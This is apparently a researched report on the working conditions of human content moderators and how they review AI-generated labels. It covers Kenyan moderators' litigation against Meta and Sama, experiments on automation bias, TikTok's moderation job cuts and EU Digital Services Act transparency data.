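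### The moderators in Nairobi

In 2019 Facebook hired the contractor Samasource, now Sama, to moderate posts from sub-Saharan Africa. Sama recruited people in several countries and moved them to Nairobi, as Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Content Exposure*. The moderators say they worked eight to ten hours a day on explicit material, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*.

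*The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) reports that, according to court filings, workers at first had 70 seconds per item, and later 50, to read the post, look for violations, decide and apply a label. Over seven working hours, the change would raise the number of items from 360 to 504. Fifty seconds is more than twice what the Indian moderators had, but not obviously generous, because much of the Nairobi material was video and a clip can easily last longer.

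Muthoni (2026) reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that one petitioner said his job interview had given no warning of what he would see. One of the first videos he reviewed showed Boko Haram militants killing five captives, he said, but he stayed because he did not want to lose a job he had just started. Other moderators said in their petition, quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, that they also stayed because they were keeping toxic posts away from children and sparing families the sight of dead relatives online. They were trying to prevent harm, so they had what the EDPS calls fitting intentions. Any failure of judgement in Nairobi is more likely to have come from the time limit, the scoring or exhaustion than from indifference.

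Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, examined 140 of the petitioners about a year after they had stopped moderating. His reports to the court describe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder. According to Odongo, 81 per cent of those Kanyanya evaluated, or about 113 people, had severe or extremely severe PTSD. At least 40 of the moderators in the case were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills. Kanyanya concluded that the main cause was daily exposure to extremely graphic posts.

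A psychiatrist's examination is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, and symptoms that last a year are hard to attribute to short-term stress at work. But Kanyanya examined the moderators for a lawsuit they had chosen to bring, and the published figures include no comparison group. The moderators had also lost their jobs, and some were migrants whose right to stay in Kenya depended on their work. These problems could worsen depression and anxiety, so the examinations cannot show how much of the illness came from the posts.

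Selection is unlikely to explain everything, though. The Nairobi site lost more than 200 positions when it closed, according to Toussaint Nothias of New York University, who reviewed the litigation in March 2026. For a workplace of roughly that size, 113 severe cases would be a very high number even if every moderator outside the examined group was healthy.

Pay is the other main grievance. The petitioners say that they earned about $2.20 an hour, while moderators doing similar work in other countries earned $18 to $20, though this comparison ignores differences in living costs. Odongo also gives a monthly wage of about 21,000 Kenyan shillings. At the hourly rate in the same article, 283 shillings, that is 74 hours' pay, or less than two weeks of full-time work, so the two figures probably describe different groups of workers. Medical cover was around 50,000 shillings per moderator, or less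 than $400, which would not buy much psychiatric treatment.

### What the companies answer and where the cases stand

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated for Sama, filed the first lawsuit in May 2022. He accused Meta and Sama of human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and obstructing a union. In January 2023 Meta moved to close the Sama site, and 183 moderators sued over their dismissal that March. They claim that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

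Sama called Motaung's allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. Meta has argued that it did not employ the moderators and that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a foreign company. In the dismissal case, Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say that professionals were available to look after moderators' mental health.

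In June 2023 a judge rejected Meta's argument that it was not the moderators' employer. According to Nothias, the court held that Meta was their "true employer", in part because they reviewed posts in Facebook's own software. It also ordered Meta to provide medical and psychiatric care. The order was interim, so it did not settle whether the moderators' claims were true. The reasoning is still relevant to quasi-automation because a company that designs the interface and writes the rules strongly influences how a contractor's employees decide.

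The two sides then tried mediation, which failed. In December 2023 another judge declined to hold Meta in contempt of court, but said the case would get priority if the parties did not settle, as Malalo and Holland (2023) reported in *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court*. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals and allowed both lawsuits to continue.

The cases have moved slowly despite being given priority. In February 2026 the labour court postponed rulings in both, and a petitioner complained that "justice delayed is justice denied", according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). The court ruled in April on the consolidated petitions, which now cover 187 people. It refused Sama's request to throw out Motaung's amended petition and summoned witnesses for Meta and Sama, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner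 faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026).

One of the witnesses is Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director. The petitioners say that the affidavit O'Hanlon gave misleads the court by denying that Meta took part in hiring and dismissals and that its moderation system had surveillance features. Cross-examination about surveillance could produce sworn evidence from Meta about how its software timed and monitored reviewers, which researchers lack.

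After the April ruling, the parties waited for a hearing date, and the dispute was still open in November 2026. That month the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* makes a similar case for reform. It cites interviews by the labour-rights group Equidem with 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, and argues that outsourcing lets technology companies shift responsibility onto contractors in countries where enforcement is lax.

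Another 30 former Sama workers have brought a separate suit, Muthoni reported in August 2026. They say they had to watch sexual and violent footage, some of it from Meta's smart glasses, to train AI. Much of this work is data labelling, so it is weaker evidence about moderators' decisions, but the contractor and many of the complaints are the same. Muthoni puts their claim at 3.6 billion shillings, roughly $28 million. Odongo reports the same sum for almost 190 moderators, apparently combining the old and new lawsuits.

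### Distress, secrecy and insecurity outside the courtroom

Abdelkadir and colleagues gathered evidence outside of litigation by surveying 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries and interviewing 15 of them. They measured distress with CORE-10, ten questions about the past week that clinicians use to screen for psychological problems. Of those surveyed, 55 per cent had moderate-to-severe or severe distress. The share was 78 per cent among moderators who had worked for Meta and 47 per cent among those who had worked for TikTok.

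Some of the apparent difference in distress between Meta and TikTok moderators may arise because more of the Meta moderators had left the job. All 49 Meta moderators in the survey had left, whereas 44 of the 78 TikTok moderators were still working as moderators, and former moderators were significantly more distressed than current ones overall. Comparing only the former moderators of each company would be fairer.

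Abdelkadir and colleagues read the higher distress among former moderators as a sign of lasting harm, which fits Kanyanya's findings. But the most distressed people may be the most likely to leave, and unemployment is itself distressing. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they cannot separate these explanations. They also recruited through moderators' online groups, which may attract people with grievances. They found more distress than earlier surveys of moderators in Europe and Asia, though differences in recruitment could explain part of that gap.

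The interviews suggest that graphic posts are only part of the problem. Moderators also blamed low pay, expired work permits, hostile workplaces and wellness programmes that did not help. However, Abdelkadir and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Spence and DeMarco in which 60.6 per cent of moderators at an Asian contractor said its wellness service made them feel valued or heard. That is more than the African interviewees reported, although feeling valued or heard falls short of recovering.

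Secrecy agreements make it harder for moderators to get help. Odongo reports that many Kenyan moderators could not tell a therapist what was causing their symptoms, because they had signed agreements not to discuss the work. Muthoni describes an exit form, filed in the 2026 lawsuit, that bound departing workers to silence for five years. Secrecy also affects the research. The best survey of African moderators, by Abdelkadir and colleagues, includes no current Meta moderators, partly because the company's new African site was secret and its staff might face scrutiny for taking part.

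Job insecurity also discourages complaints. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 staff in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Workers told AlgorithmWatch about being "on the bench", waiting months without pay in case the contractor called them back. A moderator in that position would take a considerable risk by challenging an audit result. *Engineered Precarities* (2026), from Germany's development agency GIZ, says that algorithmic management makes such work more precarious and that rules on this kind of management are only beginning to develop in the Global South.

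### Does harm to moderators harm their decisions?

The evidence that moderators suffer is much stronger than the evidence that their suffering changes their decisions. Kanyanya diagnosed illness, and Abdelkadir and colleagues measured distress, but neither tested whether a distressed moderator makes more mistakes. The Indian researchers acknowledge that little data exists on how working conditions affect decisions.

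Psychological harm probably affects moderators' decisions, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Earlier research cited by Abdelkadir and colleagues found both avoidance and hypervigilance among moderators. A moderator who cannot bear to look at a video may approve the software's verdict after two seconds, while a hypervigilant one may remove harmless posts. If both reactions occur in the same office, the average removal rate could stay the same while individual decisions get worse.

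Chatterjee's observations are the best evidence of harm to moderators' decisions, and they concern time pressure and screen design more than trauma. The cut from 70 to 50 seconds in Nairobi would allow a stronger test if Meta or Sama still has the records. A blind second review of posts from before and after the cut would show whether decisions got worse. The old accuracy scores would not be enough, because moderators might have maintained them by getting better at guessing the auditor's answer.

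One experiment, *HateBuffer* (2025), measured both wellbeing and decisions. It tested software that softens the wording of hateful comments before a moderator reviews them. Eighty participants played moderators for a fictional news platform, with a control group, and the researchers interviewed participants afterwards.

Participants who used the software rated the comments as significantly less hateful, and in interviews they called it an effective buffer against absorbing the emotions and prejudices in what they read. But their mood and fatigue were no better than the control group's. Their accuracy did not fall, and their recall, the share of hateful comments they caught, rose slightly.

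The result on accuracy is encouraging, since softening a comment could make the moderator miss what is wrong with it. However, many platforms decide whether to remove or de-rank a post based on how bad it is, and a moderator who finds the softened version less hateful might choose the milder penalty. This would not show up in accuracy or recall if they count only whether the moderator spotted the hate speech. Softening also gives the software another way to influence the decision, because a moderator who does not check the original is judging the machine's paraphrase.

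The lack of improvement in mood or fatigue is harder to interpret. The volunteers in the simulation had not spent years doing the job, so they may have had little distress for the software to relieve. Rewriting text also would not make videos of killings and abuse, which feature heavily in the Kenyan moderators' accounts, less distressing.

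## Moderators who check labels applied by AI

In a newer form of moderation, software labels a post with the rule it appears to break before a reviewer sees it, and may highlight a phrase or circle part of an image. The reviewer then confirms or corrects the label. For an August 2025 article, reprinted in The Star as *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*, Bloomberg interviewed 13 professional moderators about such tools. One of them, Kevin (a pseudonym), works for a contractor and reviews TikTok videos from sub-Saharan Africa. In one video of a car's dashboard, the software pointed to the low fuel gauge when it should have pointed to the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres an hour.

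### How a label changes the question

A label can say that a post breaks the rules, which rule it breaks and where the evidence is. The software may have been right to flag the dashboard video even though it marked the wrong dial. If a reviewer removes the video but doesn't correct the mark, this will be recorded as agreement in a log that only tracks whether posts stay up. An auditor would need separate override rates for the verdict, the rule and the marked area.

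A label changes the reviewer's question from whether anything in the post breaks a rule to whether the label is right, which can take much less looking to answer. Suppose software marks a swear word three seconds into a video, and the speaker threatens someone at forty seconds. A reviewer who checks only the marked word will correctly confirm the label but miss the threat.

A missing label can also cause automation bias, when a reviewer knows that software has already passed a video. Alistair Law, one of TikTok's policy directors, told British MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026) that TikTok scans videos at upload and checks them again if they become popular, sending some to a person.

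Correcting a label is extra work. Kevin enters very specific labels for everything he sees, and for a video of a fight he had to answer a string of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a hand came down at a particular speed. He believes that his corrections are training the system that will replace him, though his bosses have not said so. He also notices that colleagues often review the same item, but this is weak evidence by itself because contractors use duplicate reviews to score accuracy. The question about the hand's speed is stronger evidence, because moderators don't need that detail to decide whether to remove a video.

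Law's evidence to MPs makes Kevin's suspicion more plausible. Law said that some of the people whose jobs TikTok cut in 2025 had been labelling content for AI, and that technical development had superseded that work. A moderator who expects to lose their job in the same way has a reason to correct labels less carefully. Daily quotas also discourage corrections, because confirming a wrong label is usually quicker than fixing it. If the company then trains its software on the confirmed labels, the software will learn to treat its own mistakes as correct.

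### What a 70 or 80 per cent failure rate can show

Twelve of the 13 moderators told Bloomberg that the tools made their work harder. Kevin estimated that the AI failed up to 70 per cent of the time. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a moderation contractor in Kazakhstan, said the AI's suggestions failed to match about 80 per cent of the time, and added, "We don't even look at them."

These are impressions, and people who have stopped looking at suggestions cannot accurately count the bad ones. The moderators also fear for their jobs, and 13 people who agreed to talk to a journalist are not a random sample. "Failure" could mean a wrong verdict or only a misplaced circle.

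Even an accurate count would apply only to the posts that moderators see. Suppose software handles 950 of 1,000 videos by itself and gets 19 wrong. It labels the 50 hardest videos too, 35 of them wrongly, and sends all 50 to moderators. The moderators see a failure rate of 70 per cent, while the rate across all 1,000 videos is 5.4 per cent. Kevin's estimate could therefore be correct even if TikTok is right that its software works well overall.

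The interviews are better evidence about how people respond to a tool they distrust. Kadenova's team ignores the suggestions, which is the opposite of rubber-stamping. Software still chooses the posts, but the moderators judge them for themselves. It is sensible to ignore a tool that is usually wrong, although the team will also miss its correct suggestions and may keep ignoring it after it improves.

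Moderators who distrust the AI still have to do the extra work it creates. Michael Nkoko, who moderated for a Meta contractor, said that senseless removals by the AI led to appeals, which he had to handle while meeting the same daily quota.

TikTok told Bloomberg that its use of AI to support moderation was at a very early stage, that new tools had to meet "firm quality benchmarks", and that AI could improve moderators' wellbeing. It also said that its moderators had removed 60 per cent fewer shocking or graphic videos as software took on more of them. This reduction is a benefit, given the evidence from Nairobi of psychological harm, but it does not show how often the software's suggestions are right.

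### An experiment with Snapchat's moderators

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested labels on 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat, who each judged 2,400 short texts in English. For 800, the moderator saw only the post. For another 800, the screen also showed the general wording of the rule that the post supposedly broke. For the other 800, it highlighted phrases in the post and gave the role of each, such as "target" or "dehumanising comparison". The researchers varied the order and rotated the posts between the three formats.

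| Added to the post | Average change in time | Significantly faster | Significantly slower | Used it consistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the rule | None (0.02 seconds) | 20% | 28% | 8% |
| Highlighted phrases | 1.34 seconds faster | 36% | 12% | 60% |

The moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post, and highlighting saved 7.4 per cent of that time. Over seven working hours, this would raise the number of posts a moderator could check from about 1,390 to 1,500, which is also the daily benchmark that moderators in India described.

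The researchers also planted errors in each format: 10 per cent of the posts broke no rule but came with an explanation suggesting that they did, and another 10 per cent broke a rule but came with the wrong explanation. The moderators' accuracy on each group did not differ significantly from their accuracy when they saw the posts alone. This is good evidence against rubber-stamping, because the test covered about 2,000 judgements of each kind of error in each format, though it could still have missed a small effect.

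The result may not carry over to Kevin's job for several reasons. The moderators knew that the researchers were timing them, but they had no quota to meet. The researchers told them to judge the post and not the explanation, whereas Kevin also has to correct the label. The simulated tool's verdict was also right 90 per cent of the time, because the researchers adapted explanations written by people. They had rejected the best published model, from 2022, because it made too many mistakes.

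Even with this tool, moderators complained about inaccurate highlights and said they sometimes had to read the whole post for context. Their habits also depended on the format. When the screen showed only the text of the rule, 80 per cent looked at it only when in doubt and 12 per cent ignored it. They already knew the rules, so they learned nothing about the post from reading them again.

### When the suggestion names the wrong answer

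People with less training follow wrong suggestions much more often. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of assistant that language models make possible. Their 450 participants in Germany were ordinary users reporting illegal posts, not moderators. Each saw a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose which provision of German criminal law an illegal post broke.

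A third of the participants worked without help. Another third saw one provision already highlighted, with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. In both assisted groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and pointed towards the same wrong provision for the other.

| | One suggested provision | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
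| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

A wrong suggestion cost the first group about 41 percentage points of accuracy and the second group only 8. The difference between the groups when the AI was right was not statistically significant. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, each group's expected accuracy is:

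one suggestion = 0.867p + 0.460(1 − p)

arguments = 0.820p + 0.740(1 − p)

On these figures, showing a single suggestion produces better decisions than showing the arguments only if the AI is right more than about 86 per cent of the time (p = 0.86). If the AI were right 30 per cent of the time, as in Kevin's estimate, people who saw one suggestion would be right 58 per cent of the time, and people who saw the arguments 76 per cent. But the formula assumes that people trust a bad tool as much as a good one, and Kadenova's team shows that they may not.

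Participants lost more accuracy when the AI wrongly suggested a closely related provision than when it suggested an irrelevant one. If better software eliminates the irrelevant suggestions first, the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are worst at catching.

Arguments for and against are also a limited remedy. They did not improve the reasons participants wrote for their reports, or make participants more lenient when the AI suggested too broad an offence. Of those who saw the arguments, 92 per cent still chose a severe penalty such as removal, compared with 82 per cent of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference was not significant. Reading the arguments added 32 seconds to the median decision time, more than the 19 seconds the Indian moderators had for a whole item.

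Another option is to show moderators the AI's evidence without its judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters checked facts on questions where an AI model was unsure of its answer. Seeing the model's judgement made the raters more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Seeing only the evidence the model had gathered raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent on the questions the model had got right, with no significant change on those it had got wrong.

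Another approach is to break the decision into smaller questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people a model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model's own answer was right, but produced no significant gain when it was wrong. Splitting the task into parts, without showing any answers, avoided this imbalance. Kevin's questions about the fight are similar, and they might protect his judgement even if they also train his replacement, as long as the software does not fill in the answers first.

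AI suggestions can still do more good than harm. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases followed some incorrect recommendations but caught most of them, and the correct recommendations helped more than the incorrect ones hurt. Without AI assistance, they had done worse than the AI on every legal requirement they checked.

The Snapchat moderators probably resisted wrong labels because they knew the rules well and only had to choose between "violation" and "no violation". Sekwenz and colleagues' participants had to choose between unfamiliar laws, so they had little basis for rejecting the AI's label. This fits Wagner's criterion of qualification, and suggests that replacing experienced moderators with cheaper, newly trained ones would make rubber-stamping more likely, even with the same software.

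### TikTok's cuts in Berlin and London

TikTok has automated more of its moderation while cutting its moderation teams. When it announced British job cuts in October 2024, it told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) that automated technologies removed 80 per cent of the content that broke its rules.

In 2025 TikTok planned to cut 150 moderation jobs in Berlin and 15 in its livestreaming division, out of 400 staff in the city. Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that tracks restructuring, records that AI or outside contractors would take over the work. The employees went on strike in July. They had spent months training the AI meant to replace them, according to The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025), and their slogan was "We trained your machines – pay us what we deserve!" Their union, ver.di, argued that moderators need detailed cultural and political knowledge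 to recognise hate speech and fake news. It also accused TikTok of blocking talks on severance pay and notice periods, and called another strike in September.

On 22 August 2025 TikTok told its London moderators that their jobs were at risk, seven days before they were due to vote on forming a union. Foxglove, a campaign group that supports the workers, reported in its press release *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London* that moderators looked at thousands of videos a day and sometimes had only six seconds to decide. Even the fastest of the 25 Snapchat moderators averaged 6.58 seconds when shown only a short text. Foxglove also said that software penalised TikTok's moderators if they did not touch the mouse or screen for a fixed time, so watching a video attentively could count as idleness. If these claims are accurate, moderators in London had a strong incentive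 to accept whatever label was on the screen.

TikTok said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using technology to make it faster and more effective. In a letter to MPs that November, it said the expected improvement would come from "AI, third parties and specialist teams", according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). The MPs complained that it had not shared the data or risk assessment behind this claim. Julio Miguel Franco, a London moderator, said in Foxglove's press release that TikTok knew AI could not do the job and wanted to move the work to countries where it could pay people less.

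TikTok's reference to "third parties" partly supports Franco, because if contractors elsewhere are doing some of the work, software has not replaced all of the human judgement that London provided. The evidence that TikTok was trying to stop the union is mainly the timing. In June it had announced more than 500 new British jobs, and Foxglove cites internal documents from May that include plans for human moderation in London until at least the end of 2025. The cuts in Berlin suggest a wider programme, though TikTok could still have timed the London announcement to disrupt the vote. Former moderators have taken the dispute to an employment tribunal, and four of them had filed a second claim by early February, according to *TikTok facing second union busting lawsuit in the UK* (Cloete, 2026).

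Law told MPs in March 2026 that TikTok had completed the cuts at the end of 2025. He said it had tested the changes for speed and effectiveness beforehand and had given some of the data to Ofcom. The cuts covered people who labelled content for AI and some who trained colleagues to interpret the rules. Software had also reduced the amount of especially graphic material reaching moderators by 76 per cent.

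The MPs were not persuaded. A police report published that day described sex offenders using TikTok's virtual gifts to reward children for performing acts on livestreams. Daniel Zeichner, a committee member, asked how the new system had missed this, and said that a human would have spotted it instantly. Law replied that users uploaded 100 million videos a day. Zeichner may be right that a human watching the stream would have spotted it, but moderators mostly see what software or users have flagged, so keeping the London team would not have guaranteed that anyone watched these streams.

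### The cuts of 2026 and what the removal figures leave out

TikTok cut moderation jobs again in July 2026, including some in Singapore, but described this as a reorganisation around key hubs and did not attribute it to AI, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). In Dublin it proposed restructuring its data and AI operations team and moving quality assurance to other regional hubs, so the people who check the software's work are also at risk, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in InternetUA's *TikTok планує скоротити 300 працівників у європейському центрі в Дубліні* (2026). TikTok planned 320 new posts in Dublin, but about 300 workers would still go overall, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs*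 (2026) reported that the company announced further layoffs there in September.

In a letter to the committee about misinformation, TikTok (2026) reported that the share of removals it made before anyone had seen the video rose from 80.1 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 to 93 per cent a year later. The share it made within 24 hours rose from 87.8 to 93.7 per cent. These figures show that removal got faster, but TikTok counts wrongly removed videos as successes and, like Meta, leaves out harmful posts that nobody removed. The last quarter of 2025 also overlapped with the London cuts, so its figures don't show how moderation worked after the team had gone.

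TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them using automated detection, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). At most about 5.6 million removals, or 62,000 a day, began some other way. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the software misses. But "automated detection" could include videos that software flagged and a person then confirmed, so the 97 per cent figure cannot be used to work out how many people still check labels or how often they disagree with the software.

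## What platforms' EU reports show about human review

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes large platforms publish figures on human review that they otherwise rarely publish. Twice a year, any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report how many moderators it has for each official EU language, how it uses automation, how often the automation is wrong, and how many users complained about a decision and got it reversed. It must also send the European Commission, the EU's executive, a record of every restriction it places on a post or user, for a public database. Common reporting templates took effect in July 2025, so the reports for the second half of that year are the first that outsiders can easily compare.

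### What the disclosures count

The template rules call for "the accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", according to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026). Accuracy is the share of all posts that the software classified correctly, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it caught. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) note in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, an audit of eight platforms, that Facebook reported 100 per cent accuracy, 96 per cent precision and 52 per cent recall for the second half of 2025.

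Those three figures are compatible. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 posts break the rules, and the software removes 54 posts, 52 of them rightly. Its precision is 96 per cent and its recall 52 per cent. The software makes 50 mistakes (two wrongful removals and 48 misses), so its accuracy is 99.95 per cent, which rounds to 100. A platform can report almost perfect accuracy while leaving nearly half of the rule-breaking posts for reviewers and users to find.

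These indicators cover only the software. The DSA does not require platforms to report how often human reviewers are wrong, or how often they reject the software's flags. The database cannot supply these figures, because a platform files a record only when it restricts something. If a reviewer clears a flagged post, no record exists, so an outsider cannot calculate an override rate.

The reports show how reviewers treat one kind of flag, a notice from a user who says a post is illegal. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists about 654,000 such notices in the first half of 2025, of which about 127,000, or 19 per cent, led Facebook to remove or restrict something. Meta says it reviews all of these notices manually, so its reviewers turned down roughly four in five. They acted on 317 of 401 notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators recognise as experts,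 though that count leaves out 339 notices that Meta could not assign to Facebook or Instagram and did not act on. Reviewers may treat flags from software differently, since many users report posts they merely dislike.

### Automation and staffing at TikTok and Meta

TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them automatically and without human review, according to Social Media Today. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU, down 41 per cent from 6,354 in October 2024. It cut jobs in Berlin during that period. Social Media Today also found that the number of EU moderators shared by Facebook and Instagram fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 in Meta's latest report.

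Facebook's report for the first half of 2025 breaks automation down by type of violation. Software made 81 per cent of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts, but the share varied enormously:

| Reason for removal | Removals | Share automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
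| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

Excluding spam, the automated share of removals falls to 66 per cent. People made most of the removals where context matters, including 89 per cent of those for violence and incitement, where reviewers may have to tell a threat from a joke. This supports the view that Facebook kept reviewers because software could not do their work. Software may still have influenced their decisions, as Meta says that a tool may highlight slurs and the names of dangerous organisations for reviewers.

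TikTok's figures for the second half of 2025 allow a rough estimate of decisions per moderator. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives about 112 million removals, 93.8 per cent of them automated. The number of moderators, 3,674, comes from Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of eight platforms' reports. Assume that every moderator worked full time, five days in seven (131 days in the half-year) and seven hours a day after breaks, and that each removal that was not automated took one person one decision:

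- 112,000,000 × 0.062 = 6.94 million removals by people
- 6,940,000 ÷ 3,674 ÷ 131 = about 14 removals per moderator per day
- 25,200 seconds ÷ 14.4 = 1,750 seconds, or 29 minutes, per removal

TikTok's moderators work much faster than that. Those in London looked at thousands of videos a day, according to Foxglove. TikTok also received about 15 million complaints in those six months. If people decided all of them, each moderator would make 31 more decisions a day and have about nine minutes for each decision. The remaining work is probably mostly checking posts that moderators then leave up or make less visible without removing. If a moderator makes 1,000 decisions a day, the 45 or so counted here are less than 5 per cent of them. The estimate is therefore a minimum, and we cannot tell from it whether moderators have enough time.

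The number of moderators is also a poor guide to how much reviewing they do. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati points out that few reports say whether moderators work full time or a few hours a month, and that some platforms count a person who speaks three languages three times. X reported 1,059 moderators in total but listed 1,088 who spoke English.

The language figures are still useful where they are very low. TikTok had 11 Danish-speaking moderators, down from 27 in 2023. Facebook and Instagram had two who spoke Latvian and one who spoke Maltese. One person cannot cover two platforms around the clock, so a Maltese post that needs judgement must wait, be handled by software, or go to a reviewer who relies on translation.

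### What audits of the database found

Each record in the Commission's database has a field for whether automation detected the content and another for whether the decision was "not", "partially" or "fully" automated. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) describes these fields and counts more than 550 million records from the database's first two months, September to November 2023. The platforms fill in the fields themselves, so researchers who use this data to see where people decide and where machines do must rely on the platforms' own reporting.

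Trujillo and colleagues analysed all 630 million records that eight social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 and compared them with the platforms' own reports.

| Platform | What its database records state | What conflicts with them |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | Little: its own report gives a similar share |
| Facebook and Instagram | No decision fully automated | Their own reports describe extensive automation |
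| Pinterest | 99% partially automated, after detection by people | Its own report gives a very high share of solely automated actions |
| X | Nearly all decisions manual | It dates practically all of them to the day the content appeared |

Trujillo and colleagues call X's records implausible. Human moderators could have handled the volume, since 220,000 records in six months is about 1,200 a day, or roughly one per moderator. But the records show manual decisions made almost as soon as posts went up, while people often report a post days or weeks later, and a human reviewer then needs time to reach it. Either software acted at once and X labelled the decisions as manual, or X entered the wrong posting dates. If the dates are wrong, they can't be used to tell whether people or software made the decisions.

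X's records in the database also cover only content that it restricted as illegal. The database omits the roughly 21 million actions that X's own report lists as taken on its own initiative under its terms of service. Even if the "manual" label is right, it applies to about 1 per cent of X's moderation.

A long delay between posting and decision is not evidence of careful review either. The median delay at Pinterest was 372 days, possibly because the company ran new software over old images.

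The contradictions predate the common templates and have continued under them. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that X described some decisions as automated in its own report but marked none as fully automated in the database. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) noted the same discrepancy for Facebook and Instagram. The totals also differ. TikTok's report for the second half of 2025 lists 259 million actions taken on the platform's own initiative, while the database lists 169 million.

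Trujillo and colleagues cannot tell which source is right, because both come from the platforms. They suggest that separate teams may prepare the two sets of figures, or that platforms interpret the same terms differently. Deliberate concealment is possible but seems unlikely in Meta's case, because Meta discloses its automation in one of the two public sources.

### Ten minutes or one click

The label "partially automated" is especially hard to interpret. Suppose software flags a video for incitement. One moderator watches all of it, looks up the speaker, checks the rule and removes the video after ten minutes. Another moderator sees the same video with "incitement" already selected and clicks "confirm" after two seconds. A platform could truthfully report both as partially automated decisions following automated detection, although only the second looks like quasi-automation. It could also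 call both manual, because a person made the final choice.

Copied decisions also make the labels less clear. When Facebook receives duplicate notices about a post, it applies the original manual decision to the rest. This is sensible because the same post should get the same answer, but if 500 people report a post, one reviewer's decision settles 500 notices that Meta describes as manually processed.

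Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define the three levels of automation more precisely. Better definitions would help, but they would not distinguish a ten-minute review from a two-second click. To show that difference, each record would need to include the software's suggested outcome, the reviewer's outcome and the time between opening the post and deciding. The Commission would also need records of flagged posts that reviewers cleared. Platforms that time their moderators already have much of this information.

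### The right to a complaint that software does not decide alone

The DSA does not require a person to take part in the original decision, so TikTok can lawfully remove 94 per cent of rule-breaking items without human involvement, subject to data protection law's separate limits on automated decisions. Users then have six months to complain free of charge. Suitably qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform may not decide complaints by software alone.

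The rule sets no minimum time for a review and does not list what the reviewer must see. A reviewer might read the user's explanation and the whole conversation around a post, or only the post and the first decision. The rule also does not say that the reviewer must be independent of whoever made that decision. "Supervision" could mean that a person examines each complaint, or that a specialist oversees software that handles thousands.

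The complaint figures for the second half of 2025 vary widely:

| | Complaints a month | Median time to decide | Reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2.5 million | 1.9 hours | 46% |
| Instagram | 1.4 million | 12 minutes | 40% |
| Facebook | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours | 30% |
| X | 105,000 | 104 hours | 6% |

X's reversal rate of 6 per cent is misleading because about seven in ten complaints to X never reached a decision. X reversed its original decision in about 20 per cent of those that did.

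Instagram's 12 minutes covers both waiting and review, which suggests automation, but Meta also had enough people to look at every complaint. Under the same assumptions as for TikTok, its 7,704 moderators would have had about 15 complaints each per working day from Facebook and Instagram together, although they had other work and some also handled posts from outside the EU. The reports do not show whether people or algorithms reviewed the complaints.

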